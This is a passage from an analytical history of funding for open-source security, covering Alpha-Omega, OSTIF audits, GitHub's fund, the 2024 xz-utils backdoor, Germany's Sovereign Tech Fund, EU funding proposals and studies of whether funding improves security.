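Alpha-Omega announced two different totals for 2024. Its *Alpha Omega 2024 Annual Report*, a post on its own site, gives nearly $4.5 million, while a revised copy on OpenSSF's site, Alpha-Omega (2025), gives nearly $6 million. The full report, Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report*, gives the exact sum of $4,548,900 and explains that from 2024 the fund counted money in the year the recipient used it, instead of the year the fund paid it out. The $6 million was probably the total under the old method, although Alpha-Omega never confirms this. If so, the rise from 2024 to 2025 was much smaller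 than it appears in the table.

Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* reports that the fund paid out over $7 million in 2025. OpenSSF puts the figure at $5.8 million across 14 projects, perhaps because it compiled its report before the year's accounts were complete. Of the $7 million, more than $3.5 million paid for security engineers at open-source foundations. Another $1.75 million went to package registries, where developers download other people's code, and $1.25 million went to audits.

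### Paying for people

Alpha-Omega has spent the largest share of its money on staff, 63 per cent in 2024. It had concluded that the most effective thing it could do for a community was to make security the right person's job. At the Python Software Foundation it funded Seth Larson, who triages vulnerability reports, patches flaws and checks how the project builds its releases. The engineer it funded at Node.js helped the project deal with 34 vulnerability reports that arrived in May 2024. Some of this work has continued after its first grant ended. The Eclipse Foundation (2025) manages the settings of more than 240 groups of projects on GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, with a tool that Alpha-Omega originally paid for.

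Of everything these funds have paid for, a salaried engineer comes closest to routine scrutiny, because an employee is still there when the next vulnerability report arrives after an audit has ended. However, most of the evidence that this works comes from Alpha-Omega and the organisations it pays, and Alpha-Omega's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) called the fund's measurement of impact "still largely anecdotal".

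Alpha-Omega has also found it hard to hand over the salaries to the foundations. It wanted to pay for the first few years, until foundations found the money themselves. By the end of 2023 both the Rust and Eclipse foundations had put security in their annual budgets, but both were still grantees in 2025, as were Node.js and the Python Software Foundation. For 2025, Alpha-Omega aimed for a third of its recipients to get security money from at least one other organisation, a modest goal for a fund in its fourth year. When it renewed support for Node.js, Alpha-Omega (2024) said it had always expected such grants to last for years.

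So a few donors are paying for what has become a payroll. Scovetta and Winser hoped to raise $10 million in 2023 from a wider group of organisations. Google and Microsoft renewed their contributions of $2.5 million each, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF welcomes new members, veteran cybersecurity expert as general manager*. Amazon's contribution brought the three companies' total to $7.5 million. The bank Citi became the fourth company to contribute in May 2025. OpenSSF had 117 members at the end of that year, and nearly all of them benefited from Alpha-Omega's work without paying into it directly. This is roughly what Varian's model predicts, with the firms that have the most to gain contributing the most.

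### Searching many projects at once

Omega was less successful. Its founders hypothesised that the right mix of people and technology could find critical flaws efficiently across thousands of projects. They released a program that ran 27 security tools on a package and summarised the results. By the end of 2022, Omega had found eleven flaws, eight of which the projects had fixed. In October 2023 Alpha-Omega stopped developing the program because the money would do more good elsewhere, and conceded that it was not a software engineering organisation.

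Alpha-Omega then paid a company, OpenRefactory, to search for bugs in open-source packages. In 2024 OpenRefactory analysed more than 9,000 packages and reported 75 bugs, or about one for every 120 packages. Thirty of the bugs were severe. Alpha-Omega took this as a sign that open-source projects are "remarkably secure" and that most of their problems come from outdated dependencies (the other packages a program relies on). That seems too generous, because the scans looked for the most common kinds of flaw, and Walden's study of OpenSSL showed that a short list of known flaws is weak evidence of security when nobody has looked hard.

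Finding bugs was only part of the difficulty. Maintainers of small projects told Alpha-Omega that they did not want more work, and many were already giving up their nights and weekends. The fund concluded that money would not fix this quickly. Marquess had had the same problem with OpenSSL's backlog of signed contracts.

Alpha-Omega therefore tried a narrower approach, starting with one large project, Apache Airflow, and the 719 packages it depends on. Airflow's developers picked 16 of those packages to contact first. They made the most progress when they got to know the packages' maintainers personally. This is slow, and each new large project needs its own introductions, so the approach gives up much of the scale Omega was supposed to provide.

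### What $20,000 buys

Alpha-Omega spent $1.25 million on more than 60 audits in 2025, an average of at most $20,800 each. At the $250 an hour that OpenSSL's foundation charged for consulting in 2014, $20,800 pays for 83 hours, or about two weeks of one expert's time. That is enough time to carefully review one sensitive part of a program, such as the code that reads files from untrusted sources, and write up the findings, but not enough to audit a library the size of OpenSSL. Alpha-Omega's grant for the OpenSSL audit was $127,968, six times the average.

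FreeBSD, a free operating system, received $137,500 in 2024 for the security firm Synacktiv to audit two components and for a review of how the project develops its code. Synacktiv found critical flaws, some of which could let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and take over the computer running it.

The average covers audits of very different sizes. According to Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025), that year's programme included seven larger audits, among them PyTorch, a library that many AI developers use to build models, and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers. It also included "rapid security reviews" of more than 20 other projects, each requiring less than a couple of hours from the reviewer and the same from the project. If 20 of the 60 audits were two-hour rapid reviews at $250 an hour, they would cost $10,000 in total, leaving about $31,000 for each of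 the other 40. A two-hour review of a database as large as PostgreSQL might show that the project has no good way to receive vulnerability reports, but it would almost certainly miss a flaw like Heartbleed.

### A broker for audits

Alpha-Omega pays the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), the non-profit that arranged one of OpenSSL's earlier audits, to arrange the larger audits. OSTIF agrees with the project on what the auditors should examine, scores candidate security firms and picks one, settles disputes between auditors and maintainers, checks the fixes and publishes the report. It can also split the bill between several funders, as it did in 2025 when Brink and Chaincode Labs, two organisations that support Bitcoin development, jointly paid for an audit of Bitcoin's main software.

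OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the year's programme at $2.8 million, including 13 per cent overhead. The remaining $2.4 million or so comes to about $50,000 for each of the 49 projects that received a direct review, or $100,000 for each of the 24 audits that OSTIF published. The second figure is probably too high, since some of the money may have gone to 25 more engagements that were under way in January 2026. Both figures are well above Alpha-Omega's average, and either is likely a better guide to the price of a full audit.

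The auditors reported 231 findings with security impact. Maintainers fixed all 50 that were of medium severity or higher and 80 per cent of the 181 minor ones, or about 84 per cent overall, though OSTIF claims "over 98%" on its website. Even the lower figure is good, probably partly because OSTIF stays with a project until its maintainers have dealt with the serious findings.

Some funders require a security audit before a project can advance. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and other software for running large online services, has spent more than $3 million on security audits and treats them as part of the checks before a project "graduates" to full maturity. Its audits in 2024 and 2025 found over 40 flaws of medium severity or worse in 12 projects, according to OSTIF's *2025 CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2026). Tying an audit to graduation means it happens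 without a scandal to prompt it. But a project graduates only once, so that audit doesn't cover later changes to its code.

### Money tied to training

GitHub started its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024, giving much smaller grants to many more projects. Each project gets $10,000, and its maintainers take a three-week course on topics such as planning for attacks and handling vulnerability reports. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, projects receive $6,000 during the course, then $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and twelve months. Holding back 40 per cent gives maintainers a reason to keep working on security after the course ends, which neither an audit nor an ordinary grant does.

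This design reaches people whom Alpha-Omega's large grants tend to miss. One of the first 71 projects was Charset-Normalizer, a 4,000-line text-encoding library that Python users download around 20 million times a day. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* reports that the 71 projects fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities and issued over 50 new CVEs. The CVEs are probably the better measure, because the 1,100 were problems flagged by CodeQL, GitHub's own scanner, whose alerts vary widely in severity. GitHub also counts as a success that 80 per cent of the projects switched on at least three of its security features, which is good for its business as well as for security.

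Log4j's maintainers took the course too, and one of them suggested that such training five years earlier might have prevented the 2021 flaw. That may be right, but by GitHub's estimate the grant pays about $500 an hour, so it covers only about 20 hours of a maintainer's time. That can improve a project's security practices but is too little to fund continuing review.

### The xz backdoor

None of these designs prevented the 2024 attack on xz-utils, the compression tools that the CII's census had flagged in 2015. Lasse Collin had maintained xz for well over a decade as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. The next year several other accounts, probably belonging to the same attackers, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin replied that his health limited what he could do.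 By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

The February 2024 release of xz contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with the right secret key run commands through OpenSSH, the remote-login program. The CII had funded OpenSSH, but the attackers did not need a flaw in it, because several versions of Linux built OpenSSH in a way that also loaded xz's code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, had not been assigned to check xz, but he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to it. He published his discovery on 29 March 2024, before the release had reached most of the systems it could have compromised.

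An audit in 2023 would have reviewed mostly legitimate code. One in March 2024 might still have missed the backdoor, because the attackers had hidden it in files that looked like test data. The lines that activated it were only in the archive that users downloaded, not in the public repository that reviewers normally read. Automated testing also had a gap, because in 2023 Jia Tan had persuaded the maintainers of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, to test xz without a feature that the backdoor would later use.

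Grants could even have made things worse. Any fund that offered xz money or training in 2023 would probably have dealt with Jia Tan, the more active of the two maintainers. An attacker could complete a security course, write an incident plan and collect the $10,000. Alpha-Omega's work on registries would have helped only in part. Alpha-Omega pays for records that link a package to the repository and the process that produced it. These records might have forced the attackers to put the lines that activated the backdoor in public view, but they would also have correctly shown that the release came from an authorised maintainer.

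Collin needed trustworthy help with xz in 2022. Alpha-Omega was making its first grants that year, but xz had no foundation that could apply for one or hire an engineer. The fund's 2024 report mentions the xz attack once, as an example of the threat to package repositories, and misdates it to March 2023. That description misses the main problem, which was that a stranger had become the person everyone trusted to publish xz.

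The funds have since started giving more attention to people in Collin's position. One of Alpha-Omega's goals for 2025 was to create a corps of security engineers who could advise small projects in a crisis, and the group first met in person that June. OSTIF lists succession planning among the security trends it expects in 2026. In 2022, though, most outsiders would have thought xz had just found the help it needed.

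## Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund and public money for maintenance, 2022 to 2026

The CII and Alpha-Omega depended on voluntary funding from companies, whereas Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund used public money. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, allocated the first money in May 2022, and the fund started work that October. It belonged to SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, and the economics ministry paid for it. According to Wikipedia's *Sovereign Tech Agency*, the aim was to make open-source software more resilient against attacks and so protect the whole German economy. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary at the ministry, said in heise online's *More than funding* that the security of open-source components depends far too often on developers who look after them in their spare time, usually without pay.

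Taxes reduce free riding more than a pooled fund can. A German company that uses OpenSSH could decline to contribute to the CII and let others pay, but it cannot opt out of taxes. This works only within Germany, however. Companies in France and the United States get the same repaired code for free, so Germany funds work that benefits other countries, much as Google and Microsoft fund Alpha-Omega's work on software that other companies also use.

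### How the fund buys maintenance

The fund uses public procurement law (Tech.eu, *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk*, 2025), so it is legally a customer that commissions work from a project instead of making a donation. No customer had ordered code review from OpenSSL before Heartbleed, but a government buying on behalf of everyone can order this kind of dull work.

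The basic conditions are in the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund*, a guide for applicants. The proposed work must cost more than €50,000, the code must carry a free licence, and no other public body may already be paying for the same activities. The fund does not pay for prototypes, and it is not looking for programs that people use directly, such as messaging apps. It judges the remaining applications on six criteria:

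- Prevalence: other technologies use the software widely.
- Relevance: it matters to at least one important part of society, such as health care or energy.
- Vulnerability: important work on it lacks money, or cannot get done for some other structural reason.
- Public interest: society, or a critical part of it, would benefit from the funding.
- Activities: the planned work is well defined, useful and realistic for the time and budget.
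- Expertise: the applicants have the skills, and they either belong to the software's community or have its endorsement.

"Vulnerability" here means a shortage of money or people, not a flaw in the code. The CII used its census to search for projects that were both prevalent and vulnerable in this sense, whereas this process starts with an application. Lasse Collin, the unpaid maintainer of xz, would have had to plan more than €50,000 of work, describe it in an online form and then wait about six months, when he was already struggling with his existing work. Jia Tan, who later put the backdoor in xz, could easily have met the expertise criterion by 2023.

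### A contract for FreeBSD

On 2 December 2026 the FreeBSD Foundation announced that the Sovereign Tech Agency, the German fund's successor, had awarded it €464,160. The money is meant to improve how FreeBSD handles important enterprise workloads, according to *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise* (Dickison, 2026). The word "additional" in the title implies that the agency had paid for work on FreeBSD before.

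An ordinary application takes about six months to become a contract. Staff first check that it meets the basic conditions and then review it against the six criteria, which can take up to ten weeks. If it passes, a programme manager agrees the scope of the work with the applicants, and the agency consults outside experts before making the final selection, which takes up to eight weeks. The legal review and drafting of the contract take another eight. If FreeBSD's application moved at the normal pace, the foundation submitted it around the beginning of June. The foundation now has to organise and deliver the work.

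The German contract pays for improvements to FreeBSD and is more than three times as large as Alpha-Omega's 2024 grant to the project, which was spent mostly on looking for flaws. This is typical of the fund, which describes development as its "primary focus" in its guide and allows security audits where a project needs them. Only part of the fund's budget therefore counts as spending on scrutiny. Development money can still do a lot for security, because it can pay for the rewriting that auditors recommend, which an audit budget does not normally cover.

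### The budget

The German government budgeted about €11.5 million for the fund in 2023 and €17 million in 2024. By then the fund was clearly larger than Alpha-Omega.

*The Sovereign Tech Fund*, by the fund's founders, Adriana Groh and Fiona Krakenbürger, reports that the fund had invested over €23.5 million in more than 60 technologies by late 2024. That is an average of roughly €390,000 each. Groh and Krakenbürger also report over 500 applications since March 2023, for work worth more than €114 million. The investments equal about a fifth of that amount, but they include some made before March 2023, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of the demand the fund met. The €114 million also probably understates the need, perhaps by a lot, because it covers only people who knew about the fund and had time to apply.

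Some of the money went to projects that appear earlier in this history. The Wikipedia article *Sovereign Tech Agency* lists €596,160 for Log4j, €200,000 for OpenSSH and €353,430 for reproducible builds. The CII had paid for the last two in 2015. Software keeps needing maintenance, so when a fund closes, somebody else has to pay for it, even if the fund's grants worked.

For 2025 the fund seemed likely to grow. In October 2024 the Bundestag's Budget Committee raised the total to almost €29 million, about €4 million more than the cabinet had planned. The fund's own line accounted for €15 million of the original plan and almost €3.4 million of the increase, as heise online's *Budget 2025* reports, which makes about €18.4 million. Members of parliament defended the extra money as an effective investment in IT security, according to Menhard (2024), in *Open Source*. (Some reports read as if funding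 was rising from €23.5 million to €29 million, but the first figure is two years' investments and the second is one year's plan.)

After the governing coalition collapsed, parliament did not approve a 2025 budget before the election, so Germany operated under a provisional one. The agency warned applicants that its decisions, which normally took six months, could take several months longer.

### From fund to agency

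The fund became the Sovereign Tech Agency in late 2024, as a state-owned company under SPRIND. Groh and Krakenbürger explained that "fund" no longer covered everything they did. The original fund remained the agency's main programme, alongside three others.

Sovereign Tech Resilience helps projects manage vulnerabilities. It pays for audits, bug bounties (rewards to outsiders who report flaws) and fixing the flaws these uncover. Paying for fixes matters because a bounty rewards only the person who reports a flaw, and maintainers still have to triage every report, including the worthless ones. A bounty without paid help could easily leave an overworked maintainer worse off.

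The Fellowship pays maintainers directly instead of funding a list of tasks, so it suits work that nobody can specify in advance, such as answering the next vulnerability report. It is closer than the main fund to what Collin needed, although somebody would still have had to notice him.

The Challenges invite proposals for solving awkward problems. In the first round, the agency asked organisations to contribute to free software they already used by improving developer tools, documentation or the security of software production. The state thus pays a few free riders to become contributors.

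### The proposal for a European fund

If German taxpayers are paying for software that all of Europe uses, one remedy is to share the cost across Europe. In July 2025 the advocacy group OpenForum Europe, with the research institute Fraunhofer ISI and the European University Institute, published a feasibility study for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund. In it, Gates, Nummelin Carlberg and colleagues explain that the fund could be either a new central EU institution or a consortium of member states that put in their own money and seek more from the EU budget. The consortium would be quicker to set up but would depend on which governments joined.

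GitHub acknowledges in *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* that it commissioned the study, and staff of the German agency contributed to it. Neither is neutral, because Microsoft, which owns GitHub, relies on a great deal of shared code, and the agency was a natural candidate to help run a European fund. The case for public money may still be right, but the study is better evidence of how a fund could work than of whether the EU should have one.

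The proposed minimum is €350 million from the EU over seven years, or €50 million a year. That is several times what Alpha-Omega spends, but still modest. It comes to 11 cents a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people, while the €29 million planned for Germany in 2025 came to about 35 cents per German. The European fund would also need money from member states to match Germany's planned spending per person.

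*OpenForum Europe Releases Public Letter Calling on the EU to Invest* (Gates, 2025) announced a campaign for the fund in October 2025. OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026) had 50 signatories by 8 May 2026, including Mercedes-Benz, Red Hat, Mozilla and GitHub. They asked the EU to make the fund a priority in its 2028 to 2034 budget, and member states to pool their money. The signatories promised to support the projects too, but said they could not do it alone. Some are large companies that profit from the code, so a sceptic could fairly ask why they don't pay more themselves. Free-riding is a partial explanation, because even a company willing to pay its own share has little reason to pay everyone else's.

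On 3 June 2026, in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*, the European Commission admitted that the €800 million it had allocated to open source in its current long-term budget lacked a strategic focus on long-term sustainability. Much EU money had gone into new technology. The Next Generation Internet programme, for instance, spread about €190 million over more than 1,700 small projects. The Commission promised an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to support essential components and keep them secure, but did not say how much money it would provide.

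The strategy includes an estimate of €2 billion over seven years. According to The DropTimes' *EU Open Source Strategy Backs Public Code With Procurement and Maintenance Measures*, this is the amount the public and private sectors together would need to raise for all the measures, not a fund that maintainers can apply to. The measures include business accelerators and training as well as maintenance. Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026), in *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source*, welcomed the instrument but called the funding insufficient. Their minimum of €350 million for maintenance would be 17.5 per cent of the €2 billion.

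One indicator for the instrument in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) is the share of the most exposed open-source dependencies that receive active support. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, will help to list those dependencies. This would link funding to a census of dependencies, which the CII never managed to do systematically. But the indicator would reach 100 per cent if every project on the list received a small payment, even if nobody had checked the code.

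The consortium model has gone ahead as a pilot. In October 2025, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands set up the Digital Commons EDIC, a legal body through which EU states can run joint digital projects. In April 2026, the French government's digital directorate (Direction interministérielle du numérique) announced the pilot of an EU Sovereign Tech Fund in *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026). Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is running the pilot, and the EU is paying part of the cost. In November 2026, the agency was still asking developers which technologies they considered critical, through its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, and it stressed that naming a project there was not an application.

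The Commission's own instrument seems further off. At a Brussels conference that month, Benjamin Bögel, from the office of the commissioner responsible, listed six next steps under the strategy. ENISA's work on risky dependencies was among them, but the maintenance instrument was not, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons Policy Summit 2026* (2026). (The €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund described by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, is a separate idea despite its name. An equity fund buys stakes in companies, and a volunteer-run library has no shares to sell.)

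### Objections to public funding

Public money can be unreliable, as the provisional budget of 2025 showed. Anke Domscheit-Berg, a former member of the Bundestag, argues in a commentary for a newspaper on public administration that Germany's 2027 budget still gives too little weight to digital sovereignty (*Wie souverän ist der Digitalhaushalt 2027?*, 2026). Supporters of a European fund can point out that the EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, which would help from 2028 onwards if the budget includes the fund. Private money has not been much steadier, as the short life of the CII showed. OpenSSL's support contracts look like the most dependable arrangement so far.

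The German fund invests worldwide, including in the FreeBSD Foundation in Colorado, and another objection is that national taxes should serve the nation. But a flaw in FreeBSD can harm a German company wherever the maintainers live, so paying only German developers would leave most of the risk unaddressed. I find no good answer to this from those who favor national preference.

A subtler problem is that governments may want control as well as security. The Sovereign Tech Agency (2025) itself promoted the EDIC by noting that over 80 per cent of the digital technology used in Europe comes from outside it. The Commission wants the maintenance instrument to give Europe the ability to "fork" projects, which means copying the code and developing it separately. That ability makes sense as insurance against losing access, but forking routinely would be expensive because each fork needs its own maintainers,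 as the split among the time-protocol developers showed. So far the pilot has kept the German approach, and its survey accepts projects from anywhere as long as they are relevant to EU states.

People also worry about officials picking winners, and FOSS Force's *Open source powers the world, but who should keep it running* (2025) asks who should decide where the money goes. The prevalence criterion largely addresses this worry, because the fund supports libraries that have already succeeded and does not have to predict which ones will. The fund also takes advice from outside experts. However, funding an established library puts a newer and safer rival at a disadvantage, because the rival cannot show that many others depend on it. This seems acceptable for security repairs, since millions of people are using the established library now.

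### Money for AI models

The agency appears not to have paid for work on any AI model. Its closest investments are in software that AI depends on. It gave €263,000 to OpenBLAS, which performs the matrix arithmetic that much scientific and machine-learning software relies on, at least on ordinary processors. It gave €1,056,672 to the Python Package Index, from which developers download most of the common AI tools. (The agency also gave €349,875 to Mamba, a program for installing software packages that is unrelated to the AI architecture of the same name.) These grants make AI tools safer to install and run, but they do not help anyone learn how a model behaves.

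Under the German criteria, a popular open-weight model could easily qualify as prevalent and relevant, and testing it could count as important, underfunded work. The licence rule would be a problem for models whose developers restrict how people may use them. The expertise rule would also be a problem, because it requires applicants to belong to the community around a technology or have its endorsement. That makes sense for repairs, because maintainers have to accept the changes, but an independent tester should not need the approval of the company whose model they are testing.

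EU funding for open models has so far gone mainly to building them. The Commission has allocated €50 million from its research programme to advance open AI models, and it is contributing €20 million to OpenEuroLLM, a €38 million project to develop models for all 24 official EU languages. OpenEuroLLM will publish its training data, training process and evaluation measures along with the weights, which should make outside checks easier. But the strategy's maintenance measures focus on code, including using AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software and improving the security of code that AI writes. The strategy has no comparable budget for retesting the models after release.

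## Studies of whether funding improves security

*Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026), written by a data scientist at the agency that runs Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, reports that the fund had put €39 million into more than 110 open-source projects by November 2026. It is still hard to say how much more secure those projects became, or what the other funds achieved. Walden studied only one library, OpenSSL. A few researchers have since compared many projects, but most of them measured how projects operate, which is easier to observe than how many flaws they contain.

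### Funding and practices in 2,000 packages

*O$$ Security* (Meyers and Brackett, 2024), published by the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, is the broadest comparison. It covers the 1,000 most popular packages in each of two registries, the Python Package Index and npm. Meyers and Brackett used a program to search for signs of funding, such as donations through the platform Open Collective, or payments through GitHub Sponsors to the project's organisation or to one of its top three contributors.

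The program recorded whether a package had a source of money but not how much it received, so a small donation counted the same as a large one. It did not check for grants from Alpha-Omega or the German fund, or for companies whose employees maintain a package. Some of the "unfunded" packages may therefore have been well funded.

Meyers and Brackett measured security practices with OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool that OpenSSF launched in November 2020. It runs automated checks on a project's public repository, such as whether someone reviews changes before the project accepts them, whether it uses fuzzing, and whether it has a published security policy. Each check gives a score from 0 to 10, and the overall score is a weighted average. Critical checks have a weight of 10, high-risk ones 7.5, medium ones 5 and low ones 2.5 (*OpenSSF Scorecard*, 2022). If a project scored 10 for code review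 (weight 7.5) and 0 for its licence (weight 2.5), and no other check applied, its overall score would be (10 × 7.5 + 0 × 2.5) / (7.5 + 2.5) = 7.5.

| Source of funding | Python average | npm average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58* | 4.26 |
| GitHub Sponsors, organisation | 6.01* | 5.68* |
| GitHub Sponsors, individual | 5.52* | 4.31 |
| Tidelift | 6.55* | 4.34 |
| Open Collective | 6.36* | 5.42* |

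An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from packages with no funding (p < 0.01). Funded Python packages scored 0.41 points higher on average than unfunded ones, while funded npm packages as a whole did not differ significantly from unfunded ones. Sponsorship of an organisation and money from Open Collective were associated with higher scores in both registries. Sponsorship of individuals and money from Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to follow security standards, were associated with higher scores only in Python.

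Most of the gap between funded and unfunded Python packages comes from the 81 packages with two or more sources of funding, which averaged about 6.5. The 214 packages with one source averaged 5.25, barely more than unfunded ones. The npm figures are less reliable. The study gives the unfunded average as 4.3 in one table and 4.21 in another, and its averages by number of funders imply an average of 4.47 for all funded packages, not 4.26.

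Even the Python result doesn't show that money improved anything, because the data are a snapshot and can't show whether the good practices or the funding came first. An active team with a capable organiser is likely both to adopt good practices and to find several sponsors. Meyers and Brackett answered their question, whether more money means better security, with "kind of". They thought it at least as reasonable that good projects attract funding as that funding improves projects.

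Scorecard also mostly measures security practices rather than outcomes. Tidelift requires the projects it pays to have a security policy, and a project can pass Scorecard's check for one just by having a file with the right name. Tidelift's npm packages scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded ones on that check but had almost the same overall average. Open Collective's npm packages scored 4 points higher for active maintenance but 1.8 points lower on the check for known, unfixed vulnerabilities, which is the closest Scorecard comes to measuring an outcome. Security can also improve without changing a project's score, for example if an audit leads the project to fix ten serious flaws.

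### Whether higher scores mean fewer flaws

The Atlantic Council's results would mean more if projects with high scores reliably had fewer vulnerabilities. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, tested this on 2,422 packages from the same two registries and found the opposite. Each extra Scorecard point was associated with half a vulnerability more. Individual practices explained at most 12 per cent of the variation in vulnerability counts. All the packages had at least one reported vulnerability and averaged 72 million downloads a year, so many people had reason to examine them. Zahan and colleagues suspected that this attention explained the result, much as attention explains the burst of reports at OpenSSL after Heartbleed.

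A later study with far more data, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), found the opposite. Across 146,951 npm packages, those with higher Scorecard scores had fewer open vulnerabilities, counting those in their dependencies, after adjusting for age, size and popularity. But the vulnerability count came from one of Scorecard's own checks, which normally feeds into the overall score, so the way the score is calculated probably explains some of the link.

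Zahan and Williams also measured how long packages kept using a dependency with a known flaw after a fixed version had come out. They had this figure for only about 22,000 packages, and the average was almost three years. Among packages of similar age, size and popularity, those with higher scores took about 75 days longer to update. The extra delay appeared mainly in older, smaller projects with few contributors, while larger and newer ones with high scores updated faster. Zahan and Williams suggest this may be because extra security procedures burden small teams. If so, a fund that pays a lone maintainer to adopt more of them could make that maintainer slower to replace flawed dependencies.

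### Paying for a higher score

From June 2022 to May 2023, Tidelift paid the maintainers of 26 projects to raise the projects' Scorecard scores. *New data showing the impact of paying maintainers* (Hanford, 2023) reports that their average score reached 7.2, compared with 3.3 for other packages. This gap is larger than the effect of the payments, because the projects already scored higher when the payments began. Tidelift says its work with maintainers over several years raised scores by 57 per cent. If that figure describes the same 26 projects, they started at about 4.6 and gained roughly 2.6 points.

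The payments probably caused much of that rise, since the scores of other packages stayed flat or fell. But Tidelift was measuring the same thing it paid for, and it sells this service, so it had an incentive to publish a good result. It is also unclear whether the work would continue if the payments stopped. According to Meyers and Brackett, 55 per cent of the group were either neutral about continuing without pay or unlikely to do so.

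GitHub's fund also ties money to security work. In *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026), GitHub reported improvements at a further 67 projects, but it was judging its own programme, and some of these projects might have made the same changes without the funding.

### What 68 grants paid for

The larger funds mostly pay for work that Scorecard would not detect. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami, 2024) sorts 68 grants into themes based on their public descriptions, with up to three themes per grant. The German agency made 44 of the grants and OpenSSF made the other 24, most likely all through Alpha-Omega.

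| Type of security work | Germany | OpenSSF |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain (how software is built and distributed) | 16 | 17 |
| Audits | 3 | 11 |
| Cryptography | 9 | 0 |
| Network security | 8 | 0 |
| Everything else | 16 | 7 |

The two funders also gave different reasons for their grants. Security was a main reason for 23 of OpenSSF's 24 grants but only 19 of Germany's 44. Germany cited the project's long-term sustainability for 18 grants, and OpenSSF cited it for one. A fall in serious vulnerabilities would therefore be a fair test of most OpenSSF grants but not of many German ones.

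Ruohonen and colleagues put the average grant at a little below "four thousand" euros, but they almost certainly meant four hundred thousand. They say the average grant would employ about six engineers for a year at €5,000 a month each, which comes to 6 × 12 × €5,000 = €360,000. Four hundred thousand also fits the German fund's average of about €390,000.

Neither funder had shown that it systematically checked the effects of its grants. Alpha-Omega had admitted this about its own grants, and the German agency's website did not mention any assessment of projects after their contracts ended. The agency does check that projects deliver the work it paid for. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU website on digital public services, a programme manager reviews the finished work and each project submits a final report. These checks can show that a project delivered a new testing system, for example,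 but not whether the system caught any flaws.

### Germany's attempts to measure its own effect

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund had published one evaluation by then, the *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023). Interviewers who did not work on the programme spoke to six of its first nine projects. Each had a contract of about €200,000 for six months. Most had used the money to speed up urgent work that they would otherwise have fitted around paid contracts. One had set up an emergency team that covered every time zone. Others accepted up to 30 per cent less than their usual hourly rate.

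These interviews show how money changes a maintainer's week, but they are weak evidence about security. Taking part was voluntary, and the three missing projects may have been less satisfied. Those who took part had reason to be polite to a possible future customer. The report came out in April 2023, a month before the contracts were due to end, so it was too early to know what would last.

According to the report, such different projects cannot be judged by the same measurements. One of the nine was curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on an estimated seven to eight billion smartphones and does not track its users. A single download can end up in every copy of a phone's operating system, so download counts are a poor measure of use. This is a good argument against ranking projects by one number, but each project can still be measured against its own aims.

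The agency later moved towards that position. One of its employees co-wrote *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024). It advises funders to start from what each grant is for, and to look separately at effects within a year, after one to three years, and later. It also warns that checking only the agreed milestones may measure compliance instead of impact. Osborne and colleagues found that nobody had yet run a randomised trial of open-source funding. The EU's Next Generation Internet programme, whose grants had passed through many intermediaries, could not supply a central list of how much each project had received, when and for what.

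*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, June 2026) was the first attempt to estimate the effect of German funding. It compared 12 code repositories belonging to four funded projects (the Python Package Index, RubyGems, Fortran and curl) with 62 unfunded repositories of similar importance. Domenech Burin first identified patterns of activity that the unfunded repositories shared over time. She then measured how closely each funded repository had followed those patterns before its contract, and used this to predict its activity without the money. The estimated effect is the difference between the predicted and actual activity.

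She worked in logarithms, so an estimate *δ* corresponds to a percentage change of (*e*^*δ* − 1) × 100. For commits, *δ* was 0.891, an increase of 144 per cent.

| Activity | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Newly proposed changes | +138% | 0.038 |
| Accepted changes | +176% | 0.040 |
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.156 |
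| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

The first four results are statistically significant, though Domenech Burin treats them as showing only the direction of the effects because their margins of error are wide. She concludes that the fund got existing developers to do more, without attracting new ones or clearing the backlog faster. The increase in existing developers' work is convincing but unsurprising, since the fund was paying people to write code. The conclusion about the backlog is weaker, because the estimate for closed issues is large and positive but very uncertain, so it cannot show that funding made no difference. The result for releases is hard to explain, and the model also fitted that measure poorly in the years before the contracts.

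None of the seven measures is a security outcome. The best comparison group would have been projects that the agency shortlisted but could not afford to fund, but Domenech Burin could not use them because they had not agreed to let researchers use their data.

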